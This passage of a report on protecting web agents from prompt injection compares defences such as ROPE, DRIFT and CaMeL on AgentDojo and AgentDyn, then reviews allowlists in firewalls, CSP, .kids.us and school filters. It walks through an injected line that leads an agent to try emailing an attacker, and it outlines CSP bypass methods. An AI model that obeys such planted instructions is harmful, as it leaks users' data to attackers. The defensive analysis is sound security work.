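4. The agent reads the document. The software labels all of its text untrusted, because anyone might have written part of it.
5. The agent obeys the hidden line and tries to email the attacker. That address appears only in the document, so the software refuses.
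6. The agent tries Lily's address instead. It appears in her verified message, and the email goes out.

The software makes the refusal at step 5 without using a language model, so rewording the hidden line wouldn't change it. The software also compares complete values, so a mention of `notevil.com` in Lily's message would not authorise `evil.com`.

Two earlier defences failed this task even without an attack. DRIFT, which generates a plan from the request, predicted that Lily's address was `lily@domain.com` and rejected the real one. PFI hides untrusted content from the planning model, which then sent the summary to the user's own address.

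### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with eleven other defences on three of AgentDojo's four task sets and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark. Its 60 tasks involve code hosting, shopping and daily life, and require the agent to revise its plan along the way. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. "Completed" is the share of tasks finished when there was no attack, and "attacked" is the share of attacks that succeeded.

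| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacked | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8% | 59.6% | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 59.4% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 58.9% | 52.6% | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detects injections | 62.6% | 56.1% | 45.0% | 33.7% |
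| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 47.4% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 44.5% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with the request masked and flags repeated actions | 58.1% | 5.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools the task shouldn't need | 55.8% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Progent | Writes tool permissions from the request | 62.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
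| DRIFT | Predicts a plan and judges departures from it | 49.0% | 2.5% | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | Hides untrusted content from the planner | 41.2% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of sensitive values | 58.9% | 3.7% | 36.7% | 0.3% |

On AgentDyn, an agent protected by ROPE could still do 79% of the tasks it could do unprotected. Every other defence that kept the attack success rate below 15% lost more than half of those tasks. Across the four models tested, ROPE kept between 59% and 84% of tasks, and only 0.2 to 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Its advantage over DRIFT was small with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it completed 22% of tasks and DRIFT completed 18%.

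ROPE has no clear lead on AgentDojo. DRIFT completed more tasks there with two of the three models, and its attack rates were close to ROPE's. Ma and colleagues explain that AgentDojo's requests specify more of the task, so a plan made in advance works well. The pattern is sharper for CaMeL, which completed about half of the AgentDojo tasks in its published results and none on AgentDyn with any model. Web research is more like AgentDyn's tasks, because the agent seldom knows in advance which pages it will need.

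The difference in security between DRIFT and ROPE grew when software rewrote the injections to beat each defence. With the model Qwen3-235B on AgentDyn, the injections' success rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT but stayed at 0.2% against ROPE.

Ma and colleagues also measured the benefit of using a router to set the rules for each task. With only its fixed default rules, ROPE completed 25.0% of AgentDyn tasks and stopped every attack. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, it completed 36.7% of tasks and let through 0.3% of attacks. The gain depended on using a strong model. With cheaper routers, ROPE completed 20 to 23% of tasks and let through 1.6 to 5.8% of attacks. When the software ignored any router changes that loosened a default rule, no attack succeeded with any router, and ROPE still completed 36.7% of tasks with Opus 4.8.

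The agents in these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist injections far better on their own, so ROPE would prevent fewer attacks on them. ROPE also needs a platform that verifies who sent each message and records where each value came from, which many platforms don't do.

ROPE treats a page's address as a sensitive value because the address can carry private data out. By default, the agent can open a link only if the link appears in the request or in content from a named source. A research agent that follows links between unfamiliar sites would need a looser rule for pages, such as the public-address check.

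### Where a source list is still needed

These designs limit what a hostile page can make an agent do, but they don't stop the agent from repeating false information. In 23 of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the standard tests, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the injection promoted. The harm was in the reply itself, so the software had no action to check. A wrong drug dose could reach a clinician in the same way, whether an attacker planted it or the page was out of date.

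Labels don't solve this, because a trusted label records who supplied a value, and that person can be wrong. For example, Lily might attach an old version of the guideline to a verified email.

The hospital therefore still needs a source list when the answer itself could cause harm and the reader can't easily check it. It also needs one for an agent that has private data and acts without supervision, because under the Rule of Two such an agent may read only trusted input.

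Some actions need a source list as well. One AgentDyn task asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE blocks the payment, just as it would block one to an attacker's account number placed there. This was the main reason ROPE blocked legitimate work. In tests without an attack, it blocked at least one action in 96 of the failed tasks, and in 83 of those the agent needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written. The hospital could allow such payments by keeping its own list of suppliers' account numbers and having the software check each payment against it. That list would be far shorter than a list of every site the agent might read.

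The same approach could work for information. The agent could read the whole web about a disease, while software checked that every dose in its answer also appeared in an official drug label. This would lose far fewer answers than restricting every question. If a fifth of a hospital's questions involved doses and it restricted only those, it would still get answers to about 83% of all its questions, at the Icelandic rates of 91.5% for the open web and 48.5% for the archive.

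Such a check would have to allow for differences in wording, because drug labels express doses in several ways. ROPE sometimes refused a legitimate action because the agent had worded an event title or a postal address differently from the user. Even an exact match wouldn't show that the agent had chosen the adult dose for an adult, so the clinician would still have to open the label.

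## How earlier systems of curated access worked and failed

Engineers recommended allowlists over blocklists long before web agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it.

Their main argument is that the designers of a large system will always overlook something. If the system refuses access by default, whatever they overlooked stays closed, and someone who needs it soon complains. A system that permits access by default leaves it open, and nobody may notice because everything seems to work.

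Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, often apply this principle to incoming connections. An office lists the few services it offers to outsiders, such as a web server and a mail server, and a final rule blocks everything else. Outgoing traffic is harder to restrict because staff need sites that nobody can name in advance. Many organisations therefore let staff open web connections to any address, which also lets them use any file-sharing or messaging service that runs over the web. A web agent mostly makes outgoing requests, so the hospital faces the harder problem.

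### Approved programs on office computers

An application allowlist controls which programs can run on a computer. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) defines it as a list of the applications and components that an organisation has authorised. The organisation's IT staff usually keep the list. Like a domain allowlist, it stops threats that nobody has identified yet.

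The staff can identify a permitted program in three main ways:

- **By its hash**, a short code calculated from the file's contents. This is the most precise method, but every update changes the hash, so someone has to approve each new version.
- **By its publisher's digital signature.** The entry still works after an update, but it can also admit other programs from the same publisher.
- **By its folder.** This takes the least work, but an attacker who can save a file in that folder can run it.

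An entry for a web domain is most like the folder rule, because it admits whatever anyone manages to store there.

Application control is one of the Essential Eight, a set of security measures that the Australian government recommends. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing application control* (2025), an organisation has to identify its approved applications, write rules that block all others, and maintain those rules. A portal where staff can install approved programs doesn't count as application control, since it doesn't stop them from running other programs. According to the guide's 2021 version, organisations should also manage every rule change formally and check the rules at least once a year.

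Even a well-kept allowlist can include programs that are useful to attackers. New Zealand's cyber security agency, CERT NZ, warns that a listed application with a vulnerability is "an easy path for an attacker". Some legitimate Windows tools can also run other code, so an attacker may not need to bring a new program. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* therefore adds blocklists to the allowlist. At the upper two of its three security levels, organisations block applications that Microsoft recommends blocking, and at the top level they also block vulnerable drivers.

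Some governments don't think a strict list is worth the effort. CERT NZ says that many organisations can meet the same aim with modern security software that detects and blocks malicious activity. The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* adopts its own risk-based approach because the national model lacks flexibility, although that criticism applies to all eight measures, not specifically to allowlisting. An allowlist is easiest to maintain on a machine with a fixed job, such as a payment terminal, and much harder on the laptop of a researcher who tries new tools every week.

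### Approved scripts on websites

Websites have used allowlists against cross-site scripting, an attack that closely resembles prompt injection. An attacker gets code into a web page, for example through a comment form that doesn't filter it out. A visitor's browser then runs the code as if the site's developers had written it, so the code may be able to read the visitor's data or act in the visitor's name.

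Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site's developers tell the browser which scripts to run. Originally, the policy was mainly a list of domains. If an injected comment tried to load a script from an unlisted domain, the browser would block it.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues measured how well this worked. As Google engineers, they could search the company's index of about 106 billion pages, where they found 26,011 distinct policies. They then used software to check each policy for known ways to bypass it.

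| Policies | Number | Attacker can bypass the policy | List includes an unsafe domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced and meant to stop injected scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Strict, with no obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The figure of about 95% exaggerates the weakness of the lists themselves. Most of the policies had a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which lets the browser run code written directly into the page, so an attacker didn't need a listed domain. The last row is a better test of allowlists because it covers developers who had avoided the obvious mistakes. About two in five of them had still listed a domain that an attacker could use.

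These domains were mostly reputable. Of the 15 that developers listed most often for scripts, 14 had features that could help an attacker, including several of Google's own. One common feature was a data service that let the requester choose the name of a function to put at the start of its reply. An attacker could use it in three steps:

1. The attacker puts malicious code where the service expects the function name.
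2. The service returns a reply that begins with that code.
3. The browser runs the reply because it came from a listed domain.

Attackers could also use a copy of AngularJS, a popular programming library, hosted on a listed domain. AngularJS runs instructions it finds in the text of a page, so an attacker who could add text to the page could load the library and use it to run their own instructions.

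Neither feature was a fault in the listed site. The site's owner had no reason to remove either one, and might not know that other sites' policies relied on the domain. Developers could narrow an entry to one path on a domain, but an attacker could get around that with a redirect.

Longer lists were much less safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Probability explains part of this. If each domain had an independent 10% chance of offering an unsafe feature, a list of three would have a 27% chance of including at least one such domain, and a list of 12 would have a 72% chance.

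### The work of keeping script lists current

Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive to track the Content Security Policies (CSPs) of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. CSP has a trial mode in which the browser reports what a policy would block without blocking it. Of the 449 sites that tried a content policy in this mode, only 130 (29%) went on to enforce one, and 233 never enforced a CSP of any kind.

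Airbnb's experience shows how much work a list could take. It began a trial in November 2014 with 17 permitted sites. The list had grown to 21 sites by March 2015, when Airbnb replaced it with a rule that allowed scripts from any site with an encrypted connection. Between May 2015 and December 2017, Roth and colleagues counted 222 changes to the policy, all to the hashes of scripts written into Airbnb's own pages. The rule that allowed any encrypted site stayed in place throughout, so the policy offered little protection. Airbnb enforced a limited list of domains in March 2018, more than three years after the trial began.

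Some lists contained domains that an attacker could take over or exploit. Of 373 sites that listed at least one domain for scripts, 50 listed one that had expired, contained a likely typing error, or pointed to a private network address. The credit company Experian's site, for example, listed the apparent misspelling `optmster.com` for seven months. Salesforce's expired domain was a later example of the same problem.

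### From domains to tokens

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed approving individual scripts instead of domains. Each time a page loads, the site's server generates a random token, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script the developers wrote. The browser runs only scripts with the right token, so an attacker can still inject a script but can't guess the token needed to run it. Another setting, `strict-dynamic`, lets an approved script load others, so developers don't have to list every supplier.

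Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, switched from a list of allowed domains to tokens. During 2015, the list had needed five major changes and had grown to 15 long addresses, at least one of them still unsafe. After the switch, the policy needed no further changes up to the time of the study. This evidence comes from the people who proposed the design. The application's scripts also already carried tokens, so other sites would probably have found the change harder.

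Google's wider rollout took far more work. Dworken (2024), in *A Recipe for Scaling Security*, reports that the security team filed almost 800 requests asking product teams to adopt the new policies, and estimates the total effort at four or more years of an engineer's time. By 2024, 96% of Google's most sensitive services enforced a policy.

*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reports that Google received fewer than one report of cross-site scripting a year across hundreds of applications built on its secure frameworks. Those frameworks also check code before release and control how pages are assembled, so the result can't be credited to tokens alone. Google kept the domain lists too, as a second layer that limits the damage if an outside supplier's script turns malicious.

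Ten years after the Google study, most other sites that restrict scripts still don't use tokens, the safer method. HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of websites, found that 21.9% had a policy in 2025. Among those with rules for scripts, about 20% used tokens, compared with 5% of the sites Roth and colleagues studied in 2018, and 92% still had the unsafe inline setting, although browsers ignore it when a token is present. Report URI (2026), a company that sells monitoring for these policies, found tokens in 24.7% of the 170,057 policies it collected in June 2026.

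### A children's corner of the web

In 2002 the US Congress created .kids.us, a set of web addresses reserved for material suitable for children. NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, described it as a safe space for children under 13. Neustar, the company that managed .us addresses, ran it under rules set by Congress. Sites had to pass a content review and offer educational or informational material. They could not link to anything outside .kids.us, and the rules tightly restricted messaging.

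eWeek's *New Kids Domain Open for Business* reported more than 1,000 registrations around the launch, and a Neustar representative expected "a niche corner of the Internet". It turned out to be much smaller than that. According to Hogan Lovells (2012), Neustar cut prices considerably in 2007 and offered cash prizes for new sites in 2010, but registrations stayed low. Ordinary .us addresses, which had no such rules, had passed 1.26 million by 2007, as NTIA (2007) records.

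By 2011, the children's namespace .kids.us had 651 registrations but only six active sites, which together had 470 visitors a year. These figures come from the usTLD Stakeholder Council's *Suspension of Kids.us Namespace* (2015), which attributes much of the failure to the restrictive rules. A publisher had to build a separate site and keep it within the rules to reach very few people, and all six remaining publishers had fuller sites elsewhere. With so few sites, children had little reason to visit, which gave publishers even less reason to join.

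The US government suspended .kids.us on 27 July 2012 (Murphy, 2012, *American government kills off .kids.us*). By then parents had filtering software and plenty of good children's sites to choose from. The domain's rules had also been hard to fix because only Congress could change them.

### Filters in schools and libraries

Schools and libraries mostly chose filters based on blocklists. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 made filtering a condition of certain federal funding, so these filters reached far more children than .kids.us did. Filter vendors generally maintain the lists and sort them by subject, and each school or library chooses which subjects to block.

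In a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested how much useful material such filters blocked. They searched for health information and for pornography, then checked which of the resulting sites the filters blocked at three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
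| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The most restrictive setting blocked only four percentage points more of the pornography than the least restrictive, but about 17 times as many health sites. Some subjects fared worse than the average. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some searches on sexual health and homosexuality, so a teenager looking up condoms was much more likely to meet a blocked page than one looking up diabetes.

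In 2003 the US Supreme Court upheld the law as it applied to libraries. The lead opinion relied partly on adults being able to ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Like the hospital's exception requests, that remedy doesn't help with sites that nobody knows to ask for.

### AOL and the other closed services

In the early 1990s, many Americans first went online through AOL, CompuServe or Prodigy. Subscribers dialled into each company's own computers and found news, games, shopping and message boards that the company had produced or arranged with partners. This was easy for beginners because they could find everything through one program, but they could read only what the company chose to include.

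The web let people publish without AOL's permission. By the mid-1990s, all three services had added web access. AOL kept growing for years and peaked in 2002 at more than 26 million American subscribers. By then, its members could visit any website. It then lost customers as people moved from dial-up to faster connections sold by cable and telephone companies. In 2006, it made most of its services free to people who got internet access elsewhere.

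AOL's decline is weak evidence against curated content, because its dial-up business was failing at the same time. Its decision to add web access while it was still gaining subscribers is better evidence, because it suggests that AOL didn't expect its own collection to be enough for them.

The closed service also didn't protect members from one another, because AOL could choose its publishers but couldn't vet what millions of subscribers wrote to each other. Fraudsters on AOL posed as staff in messages and asked for passwords, and the word "phishing" comes from this period.

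### How agents differ

The table compares these systems on three points that affect how well a list can work.

| System | What a permitted item can do | Are the needs known in advance? | How often something new comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved programs | Run code | Mostly, on a machine with a fixed job | With each new program and many updates |
| Website scripts | Run code inside the page | Partly, since developers write the page but suppliers change their scripts | Often weekly or daily on a large site |
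| Children's sites and filters | Inform or upset a reader | No | Whenever a reader looks for something new |
| Closed services | Inform a reader, or carry messages from other members | No | Whenever subscribers want something the company lacks |
| Web agents | Inform the model, and possibly instruct it | Only for narrow tasks | Up to hundreds of pages in one task |

A browser normally distinguishes scripts from text, but CSP's domain lists failed when a feature on a listed site turned an attacker's text into code. An agent potentially faces the same problem on every page, because the model reads facts and instructions in the same stream of text. The hospital therefore can't make a listed site safe by removing a few risky functions, as a website owner might. However, one unsafe entry on a script list could defeat the whole policy, because a browser runs every script it accepts. An unsafe entry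 on an agent's list gives an attacker only a chance of success, because the best current models rarely follow injected instructions.

Website developers had a much easier list to write than the hospital does, because they had built the pages themselves and could have the browser report every script it loaded. Even so, fewer than a third of those who tried out a content policy went on to enforce one. The hospital can't know which pages a clinician's next question will require. Its list is easier to write for a narrow task, such as checking drug labels, where the agent resembles a machine with a fixed job.

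Speed makes approval by hand even less practical. Airbnb's 222 changes over two and a half years average about one every four days, and a research agent can request more new pages than that in an afternoon. CSP tokens solved this problem for scripts because the server attaches them automatically. OpenAI's exact-address check also approves individual addresses without a person. But a token shows only that the site's developers approved the script. Nobody can attach a similar mark to every accurate page on the web, so automatic approval can limit where data goes but can't determine what an agent should believe.

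Refusal by default also loses some of its advantage with agents, because wrongful refusals are harder to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice them quickly, and an employee whose program won't start does call the IT department. But an agent that can't open a page may use another one and write a fluent answer, without the clinician ever learning that a better source existed. The hospital would therefore have to record what its list blocks. The open-web trial suggested earlier would record what the list would block before it takes effect, much like CSP's trial mode.

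The hospital should sort those records by subject, because a serious gap in one subject can be invisible in an average, as it was for sexual health in the school filters' average. The filters' strictest setting is also a real example of the trade-off shown in the invented table of minimum scores.

The failure of .kids.us is less relevant to an ordinary allowlist, because Congress needed publishers to build new sites, while the hospital can list journals and agencies that already exist. The hospital would face a similar problem if it accepted only sources with a special connector or a version written for agents, since publishers would have to do extra work for a small audience. The rules for .kids.us were also hard to change because they were set by an Act of Congress, but the hospital can authorize someone to add a source the same day.
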